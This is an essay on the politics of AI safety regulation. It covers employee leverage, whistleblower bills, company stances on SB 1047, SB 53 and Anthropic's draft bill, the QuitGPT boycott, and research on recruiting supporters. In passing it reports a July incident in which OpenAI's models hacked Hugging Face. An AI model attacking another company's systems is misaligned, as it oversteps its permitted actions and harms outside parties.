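An employee with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if a safety rule lowers the company's value by 1%. Shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His willingness to lose the money made his warning more believable.

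Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Companies have a good reason to keep some things secret, since a leaked model design could help a rival or a hostile government. Anthropic recently agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, but excluded model architectures for this reason.

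A dispute at OpenAI shows that a breach of secrecy can be hard to distinguish from dissent. Around the end of September 2026, the company fired Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

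The three dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's audit of the July incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her do for recruiting (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a joint letter, the three warned that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

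The public evidence does not settle who is right. But an unexplained dismissal can silence colleagues even if the company had a good reason for it, because they can't tell what led to it. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including open discussion with outside safety groups. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it. The three researchers asked for written rules on how employees may work with such groups. Those rules would be better evidence that the company agrees, because staff could hold it to them.

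Staff also disagree among themselves, as the share who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that concern about catastrophe tends to increase with seniority. If so, many of the people staff are trying to persuade already agree about the danger but carry on because they expect their rivals to do so anyway.

Automation may eventually reduce the influence of all these employees. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In the invented example above, suppose AI systems could do much of a departing researcher's work, so that each resignation cost the company $1 million instead of $5 million. The expected cost of ignoring the letter would fall from $200 million to $40 million. The few people who direct the AI systems might become even harder to replace, but a company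 can satisfy a few people more easily than a few hundred. Staff therefore probably have the most leverage before the automation of AI research, which many of them fear, gets under way.

### Whistleblower protection

Legal protection would make it less risky for staff to speak out while still employed. It would also strengthen a group that tends to support other AI safety rules, much as Social Security turned retirees into a group that defends the program.

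California's SB 53 offers some protection, mainly to employees who report a catastrophic danger, which it defines much as New York's law does. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law might well not cover someone like Coxon, who trained models.

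Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold than California's. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, note that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. The warning would probably not meet California's threshold, because the attack hit only one company's systems, but it might qualify under Grassley's bill.

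The bill would also cover former employees and contractors and allow six years to file a claim, but unlike the securities fraud programme, it offers no reward for reporting (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)). In June 2026 Grassley and a Democrat, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November.

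This kind of protection has gaps. It would not protect employees who object to an executive's political donations, because they are not reporting a danger, and it might not protect someone who took concerns to an outside nonprofit such as METR instead of to the company or the government. A law can give fired employees a hearing, but they would still have to contest the company's explanation, and the motive might still be unclear. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

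States can encourage whistleblowing without waiting for Congress. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website (Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*). The complaints could also help her enforce the RAISE Act by letting her compare them with what the companies disclose.

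### Money from public offerings

Many employees will soon be able to give far more than $215,000. In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings likely to be among the largest ever. Many people with several million dollars in shares could afford to give, for example, $100,000. If each of the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave that much, they would raise about $139 million, compared with the $75 million that Leading the Future had received from the Brockmans and from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

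In *The Flood*, Leicht doubts that existing groups could use such money well. Only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to take it, and most use the same tactics. Donors' views vary widely: some would nationalise the AI companies, while others think releasing models gradually in public is the only way to make them safe. Leicht also fears that large sums passing through a few groups will provoke opponents to match them and scare candidates away from the subject. He wants many separate organisations suited to different parties and beliefs, and wants donors to announce their interests early so that these groups exist when the money arrives.

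Leicht admits to some bias, because he liked a federal bill that the leading safety groups attacked. He also takes seriously the opposing argument that one well-funded effort with a clear strategy can win where scattered ones fail. He replies that the first money does most of the good, by making politicians interested in AI safety, while later money mostly makes elections more expensive. That seems right for a legislator who has never thought about the subject, but less persuasive for one who already faces millions of dollars in hostile advertising and may want to know that somebody will respond to it.

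AI company staff who donate to campaigns have few votes outside the places where the companies have offices. Their donations can pay for organisers in other districts, but those organisers must still find local people who care enough about AI safety rules to let the issue decide their vote.

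## AI companies, software developers and users: who gains from safety rules

In Wilson's scheme, AI companies are the natural opponents of safety rules because they bear the costs. Some support such rules anyway, and many small developers whom the rules would barely affect have strongly opposed them. The table roughly estimates how a rule requiring testing, disclosure and incident reporting would affect each group.

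| Group | What the rule costs it | What it gains | Is it organised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Staff, reports and sometimes delay | Rivals must do the same | Very well |
| Start-ups and open-source developers | Little if exempt, a lot if not | Very little | Yes, through investors |
| Firms that build on others' models | Possible loss of access to a model | Information about a product they can't inspect | Rarely on this subject |
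| Users | Slightly later or dearer products | A small share of everybody's safety | Hardly at all |
| Auditors and evaluators | Nothing | Paid work | Only after a law creates the work |

### Why a company may want rules for its rivals

Suppose two AI companies compete, and thorough safety testing costs each $100 million a year. A company that tests alone also loses $300 million of business to its rival, which releases models sooner, so it ends up $400 million worse off. If a law makes both test, neither loses customers, and each gains $150 million from the lower risk of a disaster that would ruin the whole industry. Each is then $50 million better off, so both should want the law even though neither would start testing without it.

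The figures change if one company already tests. The law then takes that company from a $400 million loss to a $50 million gain, an improvement of $450 million. Its rival ends up $250 million worse off, because it had been profiting from the other's caution. A company may therefore support a rule only because it already complies.

A large company may also have a less respectable reason to support a safety rule, which is to keep small rivals out. If complying costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half.

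Alliances between such companies and sincere reformers are usually called "bootleggers and Baptists", after the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the late 1970s, he found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared them to the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers like them because they shut down the legal competition. The moral cause gives politicians a public reason to act, and organised interests can supply the resources politicians need to get elected.

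*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another regulatory economist, concludes that the pattern is universal. That is also a weakness, because critics can call a company a bootlegger if it supports a rule and accuse it of protecting its profits if it opposes one, so neither position tests the theory. The terms the company asks for are more useful evidence, especially whether they burden small rivals and how tightly they bind the company itself.

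### Anthropic and its draft bill

Anthropic is the obvious test of the theory because it has backed regulation more than its rivals have and funds pro-regulation political groups. In 2024 it objected to an early version of California's SB 1047, partly because the bill would have let the state attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster occurred (Fortune, 2024). The legislature narrowed that power and dropped a proposed regulator. *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) describes the company's shift to cautious support and its remaining concerns about binding requirements for auditors.

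In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that Anthropic already did the testing and disclosure the bill required, and that other large companies could do so too. Anthropic's position resembles that of the company in the example with $450 million to gain. But Amodei also praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies, whereas a company hoping to crush start-ups would have wanted the bill to cover them. He said Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or be accused of it.

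In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed much stronger rules in its Advanced AI Framework. Independent evaluators would examine the models of the largest developers, and the government would have some way to block or deter dangerous ones. The company wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and that any preemption should be narrow even then.

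In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

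Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said Anthropic's bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. In remarks quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin complained that the bill would require a judge to consider the harm to the developer from stopping a model but not the harm to the public from leaving it running.

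Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the federal bill was weaker than Anthropic's framework and, in places, than state law. He argued that by Anthropic's June standard, the bill should not have overridden any state law. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, also questioned whether it met that standard, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). Zvi thinks Anthropic put its business interests and its fear of the government ahead of safety.

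Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the bill in a statement reproduced by Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino gave several reasons for its terms:

- It was a discussion draft for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted.
- Some members of Congress will not vote for a bill that does nothing to limit regulation, so advocates have to offer some preemption.
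- The power to halt a model is substantial, and courts should guard against its abuse.
- The thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law.

Cimino also promised to narrow the preemption, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He noted that the draft already let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which Zvi accepted as a big improvement on previous rules.

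Anthropic has good reason to fear a broad shutdown power. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He pointed out that the powers Anthropic had weakened were the ones a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse. But that fear does not explain the lack of licences for evaluators. Bullock expects that without licensing, evaluators will compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

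Yandle's theory only partly fits this case. The bill's weak points would have protected OpenAI and Google about as much as Anthropic, so Anthropic would have gained little advantage over its main rivals. The evidence suggests that Anthropic will accept duties close to what it already does but resist powers that someone could use against it. Advocates can probably count on its help with disclosure and testing, but will probably face a harder negotiation over emergency powers.

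David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, criticised the company from the other side, making the more traditional accusation that the bill would harm start-ups by covering too many models, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Such harm would be surprising if the bill kept the framework's financial thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that those thresholds cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending.

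OpenAI's federal proposal has also drawn criticism for spelling out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that its rules would depend on (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If Congress passed something similar, companies would be free of those state laws at once, while the public would have to wait for the federal rules meant to replace them.

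### How start-ups came to oppose SB 1047

Small developers ought to be hard to organise for the reasons Olson gave. More than 4,200 AI start-ups in California had raised money since 2020, according to the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). Few founders have time to read bills, and most would be happy to leave the lobbying to others.

Investors in start-ups had more reason to act than the start-ups themselves. If a bill hurts 100 start-ups equally, an investor who owns a tenth of each loses ten times as much as any one of them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, that it had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms. It could be the member that pays for the common effort in Olson's unequal groups. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, already had a network of founders it could ask for signatures.

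Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from its introduction in February 2024. Start-ups became much more vocal that spring, along with engineers who believed that AI needed no regulation (Bloomberg Law, *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). In June, Y Combinator published a letter in which over 140 companies opposed the bill (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*). Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

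SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which sounds remote from most start-ups. In August, Andreessen Horowitz gave several reasons for them to worry:

- Training costs were rising so fast that more start-ups would soon cross the threshold.
- The bill also covered modified copies of large models, so a small company that adapted one might have to comply.
- Executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and large companies could afford the lawyers this required.
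- If the attorney general shut down a model, every business that relied on it could suddenly lose access.
- The bill favoured companies that keep their models private over open-source developers, who let others copy and change theirs.

Some of these fears were better founded than others. The investors' evidence on training costs was that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model. The final bill also covered modified models only if the extra training cost at least $10 million. The danger of losing access was more serious, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model can follow every rule and still lose its supplier. Open-source developers also had a reasonable complaint, since they cannot recall a model once other people have copied it.

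Wiener had disputed earlier claims by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and told Fortune that SB 1047 was a "light touch, basic safety bill". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argues that the bill's real target was big technology companies, and points out that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI. The start-ups' fears may still have been sincere, but the investors who organised them also had those stakes to protect.

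Firms that build on other companies' models could have supported the bill, because they depend on products they cannot inspect, and safety tests and incident reports would give them more information about those products. In 2024, though, these firms could more easily picture losing a supplier than benefiting from a future report, and the bill's opponents had contacted them first.

### How later laws avoided that opposition

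Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for somewhat different reasons from those the start-ups gave. He objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only large models, when smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Taken literally, this objection supports regulating some of the companies that had campaigned for the veto.

The laws that followed instead exempted small companies from most duties. The comparison below draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

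| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Training cost of the model | Training computation, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Others with duties | Operators of computing clusters, auditors | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

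SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and the removal of the shutdown rule addressed start-ups' main fears. Dropping audits was a concession to the large companies, because the audit requirement in the bill's drafts applied only to large developers. The final version of New York's RAISE Act similarly adopted the $500 million threshold and left out the mandatory audits of the first draft.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed and that those close to existing industry practice have passed. Illinois is a partial exception because its law requires audits, but OpenAI endorsed it. Keeping bills close to industry practice also leaves Newsom's objection unaddressed. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy if smaller developers began to create catastrophic risks, but legislators also removed that provision.

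Exempting start-ups makes a bill easier to pass because they have no reason to fight it, but it also gives them no reason to defend the law from Congress.

### Why users are not a constituency by default

More than a billion people use AI, but most of them have little reason to organise for safety rules. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $50 a month to them gains $360 a year, while the safety rule in the first section's invented example was worth $10 to each citizen. Rules like California's do not take away anybody's chatbot, but a company could frighten its users by suggesting that such rules might.

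Users who dislike a company can also leave easily, so in Hirschman's terms, the option of exit gives them less need for voice. Switching from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude takes a few minutes and punishes OpenAI a little, but it doesn't require either company to test its models. Users also mostly use the product alone and have no equivalent of the shooting ranges where gun owners met.

Consumer campaigns try to turn individual users' decisions to leave into a joint demand. In 2025 users of the language app Duolingo protested after its chief executive announced that AI would take over some contractors' work. Some deleted the app, and the chief executive soon softened his message. The largest campaign so far is QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI that dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their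 subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that they were angry about the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to Donald Trump's super PAC. They also objected to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a recruitment tool based on an OpenAI model.

The #QuitGPT boycott grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, around the time Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026). In the Netherlands, the historian Rutger Bregman became a leading supporter of the boycott.

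QuitGPT's organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and they want the company to refuse to let its AI be used in mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. None of these demands is for testing, incident reporting or other AI safety rules. The organisers say they are not against AI.

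The campaign's size depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups on the website, February | 17,000 | Attack of the Fanboy |
| Claimed supporters, February | 700,000 | Futurism |
| Cancelled, pledged to quit or shared the news, March | 2.5 million | FOX 4 |
| Claimed to have "taken action", June | 4 million | Tom's Guide |
| Paid subscriptions cancelled because of the campaign (organisers' estimate) | 200,000 | *Raving Against the Machine* |

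The first two rows differ mainly because they were counted differently. Futurism's *Campaign Urges Users to Quit ChatGPT Over OpenAI's Support for Trump* took its figure from the campaign, which counted more than sign-ups. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott. By June the total also relied on social media shares and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

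Even 4 million people would be less than half of one per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If all 200,000 cancelled subscriptions cost $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. The organisers estimate that they cut its market value by $1.5 billion, about 31 times that sum, but OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so there was no market price to check the estimate against. They also say that uninstalls rose by almost 600% after the Pentagon deal, but it is hard to tell how many people left without knowing the usual number of uninstalls.

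The boycott has not clearly won any concession. The organisers say OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to staff that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly, but that admission did not amount to giving up the deal. Brockman met part of one demand in June when he decided not to make his second payment to Leading the Future, but pressure from employees is the more likely reason. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, says a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but can create pressure if enough people join.

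Large customers may be a better target than individuals. A QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year, as much as the company earns from more than 4,000 subscribers at $20 a month. Campaigning against a contract like this also gives local people a decision-maker they can meet and a reason to meet one another. QuitGPT's school clubs in Minnesota could also outlast the boycott, though organisers for AI safety rules would still have to persuade their members to take up a different cause.

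### Laws that create their own defenders

A law can also create its own supporters, as Social Security did among retired people. Political scientists call this policy feedback. In an influential 1993 article, Paul Pierson argued that policies do this by giving people resources and incentives to organise, and by changing how people understand their own interests.

AI safety rules could give companies and workers a reason to defend them by creating paid work. Suppose a law makes ten developers each spend $5 million a year on outside evaluations, and five firms share the business equally. Each firm then earns $10 million a year that it would lose if Congress repealed the law, and five firms can organise much more easily than 100 million citizens. Compliance jobs inside the AI companies would also depend on the law, and insurers might use its audits and incident reports to set prices. Even a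 developer that disliked the law at first might defend it after paying to comply, because repeal would help rivals that had not.

In 2014, the researchers Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons named groups like this "instrument constituencies", because they are held together by a particular policy tool rather than a problem or an ideology. Their case was emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists developed the idea, American regulators tried it, and a growing circle of officials, brokers, consultants and environmental groups then spread it to other countries. Some of these people wanted cleaner air and others wanted fees, but all of them gained when another government adopted the tool. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett added in 2016 that such groups often look for new problems to solve with their favourite tool.

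Most of this research consists of case studies, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. A policy tool that works well will attract experts and businesses, so a large constituency around it does not prove that their support kept it in use.

A small constituency may already support making AI developers publish safety frameworks, the central requirement of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS found that many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on the American state bills and on Europe's code of practice for AI developers. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European code. This overlap helps explain why the rules look so similar, though one would expect such overlap in a field with few experts.

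These defenders may protect a rule without caring whether it is strict. An evaluator gains when the law requires evaluations, but if developers choose and pay their evaluators, it also gains from a reputation for being easy to work with. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities that later proved worthless. Anthropic's June framework suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. An evaluator would then have much less to lose from a harsh report.

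A constituency can also keep an outdated rule in place. Yandle warned that regulation is hard to reform because relief for one group is a burden for another. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If developers learned to build dangerous models with far less computation, the law could miss those models, but the firms that evaluate the largest models would still get paid. Those firms might lobby to keep the existing tests even if the public needed different ones.

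Sometimes a rule's supporters fix it instead. In the early 2010s, the price of European Union pollution permits fell below €5 a tonne because the EU had issued too many. Supporters of emissions trading pressed governments to restrict the supply, and the price later recovered. People who know a rule well are often the first to see how to fix it, provided the law requires them to review it. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, a government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with advice from academics, civil society and the industry.

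## Recruiting and keeping supporters: messages, local organising and protest

Few supporters of AI safety rules will ever earn a living from them, so advocates need other ways to recruit and keep people. The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting people who already sympathise to act once, for example by signing a petition. Organising means turning them into members who take on responsibilities and recruit others. QuitGPT's count of 4 million people who had "taken action" is a measure of mobilisation, though its school clubs in Minnesota are a start at organising.

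Han's 2014 book, summarised in Civic Tech Field Guide's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, compares health and environmental associations that engage people well with others that do this less well. The strongest both mobilised to get numbers and organised to develop leaders. Han told Good Authority that many activists felt uneasy that "all this activity is not adding up to something bigger".

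### Han's field experiments

Han's first experiment, published in 2009, tested whether it helps when recruiters talk about themselves. According to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians on a city street and asked them to support an environmental cause. All of them heard a standard appeal about polluted water, and a randomly chosen group also heard the assistant describe learning to swim in a lake that was now in danger. Of those who heard the personal story, 68% donated, compared with 49% of the rest. If the two groups were equal in size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 percentage points, so the story probably helped, but the 19-point estimate is too imprecise to use for budgeting.

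Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, reports three larger experiments on people who already had a connection with an organisation, in this case one campaigning for health care reform. Magee gives the figures. The organisation sent its 3,750 members one of three emails asking them to sign a pledge:

| Email | Signed |
|---|---|
| Standard appeal | 3.7% |
| Also thanked members for sharing their views in the past | 8.9% |
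| Also repeated the member's own words from an earlier survey | 11.0% |

The organisation also phoned members to invite them to an event. After a standard call, 1.4% came. When the caller mentioned the member's past participation and asked how to improve the events, 11.0% came.

These are large effects for such small changes, and a computer can insert a survey answer into an email at almost no cost. But an AI safety group that has only a list of email addresses would first have to survey its members and keep their answers, as this group did. The phone experiment combined mentioning past participation with asking for advice, so it can't separate their effects. Even with the best version, 89% of members did not attend.

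### Why friends and invitations matter

Han measured what people did soon after a request. *Persistent Political Engagement*, a Hong Kong study by Bursztyn and colleagues, tested whether people keep taking part. The researchers paid randomly chosen university students to attend a democracy march in 2017 and help estimate the size of the crowd. They also varied the share of students in the same subject and year who received the offer, from none to 75%. The payment raised turnout at that march regardless of how many classmates received it, but it made students more likely to march again the next year only if many of their classmates had received it too. Organisers may therefore keep more newcomers if they recruit people who already know each other.

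*Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023) studied recruitment by supporters in online experiments with 25,000 Americans. Democrats could email Congress about climate change, and some could invite up to ten later participants to do the same. An invitation raised the share of liberals who sent an email by 5.8 percentage points and the share of conservatives by 2.1 points. Far fewer conservatives would have written without an invitation, so the relative gain was about a quarter in both groups.

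By these figures, ten invitations to liberals produce about 0.6 extra emails, and ten to conservatives about 0.2, so a chain of single invitations between strangers would soon die out. Invitations between friends might do better, but Page and Ruebeck deliberately matched strangers.

The chance to invite others also made senders 16 points more likely to email Congress than people who acted without an audience. Most of that gain seems to come from other people learning what the senders had done. When Page and Ruebeck told some senders that later participants would hear about their email only after making their own decisions, the gain shrank by just 3 points. So organisers should let supporters act where others can see them.

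The Democrats were 27% more likely to invite liberals than conservatives, even though everyone in the experiment accepted that humans cause climate change. They had nothing against working with conservatives but expected, correctly, that their invitations would have less effect on them. A group that begins with Democrats and asks them to recruit will therefore tend to stay Democratic unless someone also starts a group of Republican recruiters.

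### When persuasion works

All these experiments involved people who agreed with the cause, or at least with its premise. Changing people's minds is harder, especially near an election. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes had an effect, but it faded before election day. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

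Broockman and Kalla also found that deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks about a voter's experiences, listens without judging and exchanges stories, can produce lasting changes in attitudes. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In a later experiment on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories still had an effect four months later.

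That lasting effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation. If a population is evenly split on a question and opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves about three people in a hundred from one side to the other. At ten minutes each, a hundred conversations take nearly 17 hours, excluding time spent at doors nobody answers.

The two results are compatible. A general-election campaign asks people to abandon a party they have often supported for years, usually in a brief contact and while the other side is advertising too. A deep canvasser asks them to reconsider how they see a group of people. Asking for support for incident reporting differs from both, because most people already favour it. An organiser has little reason to spend ten minutes per voter to raise agreement from 80% to 83%. Long conversations make more sense with the few people whose opposition or indifference matters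 most, such as a union official or a pastor, and with sympathisers who might become leaders. However, the deep-canvassing experiments concerned prejudice, and the method may work less well on a technical subject that people have no stories about.

### Letting AI do the talking

AI could make conversations much cheaper. In the petition experiments described earlier, short exchanges with an AI system raised the signing rate by 16 to 24 percentage points, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked what people think of AI outreach before it begins.

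A survey experiment asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform people or persuade them. An open attempt to persuade people made them feel that their freedom of opinion was more threatened than an offer to inform them did, by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot lowered people's opinion of the organisation behind the campaign by about half a point in both countries.

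The people who worried most about AI objected most to the chatbot. By the study's estimates, the damage to the organisation's reputation rises to about 0.8 points among people with the highest possible worry score. A campaign for AI safety rules needs these people. It might not see the damage in its response rates, because on average the chatbot made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part.

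The problem may be smaller for a group contacting its own supporters, because everyone in the experiment imagined hearing from the other side. But an AI safety group takes an obvious risk if it uses chatbots to make recruitment conversations cheaper, because the people it is trying to recruit fear AI.

### Extinction or nearer harms

Advocates disagree about which danger to mention first. Many people who work on AI safety joined because they feared that AI could kill everyone, so they start with that danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this message fails with most of the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring these explanations from other subjects and have no direct evidence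 that the explanations apply to AI.

A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked only fourth among people aged 18 to 24, the age group in which they did best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked between children and existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

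This method shows which message people prefer, but not how many would act on it. Even the lowest-ranked message might prompt many people to act, or even the highest-ranked might prompt hardly any. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Without that line, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

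In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had proposed a stronger test that would randomly assign people to different messages. Its trial in March 2026 involved 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in both countries, which makes that result more believable, but jobs did much better in the American test. The American test did not include the environment as a theme, so it could not have shown its appeal.

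Other experiments complicate the advice to talk about harms close to home. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some randomly chosen emails warned that climate change would threaten the recipient's food supply or health. According to Magee, both warnings increased support for environmental protection but reduced the number of people who signed a petition, by 15% for food and 13% for health. Levine and Kline think people became less generous with their time and money because they feared for themselves.

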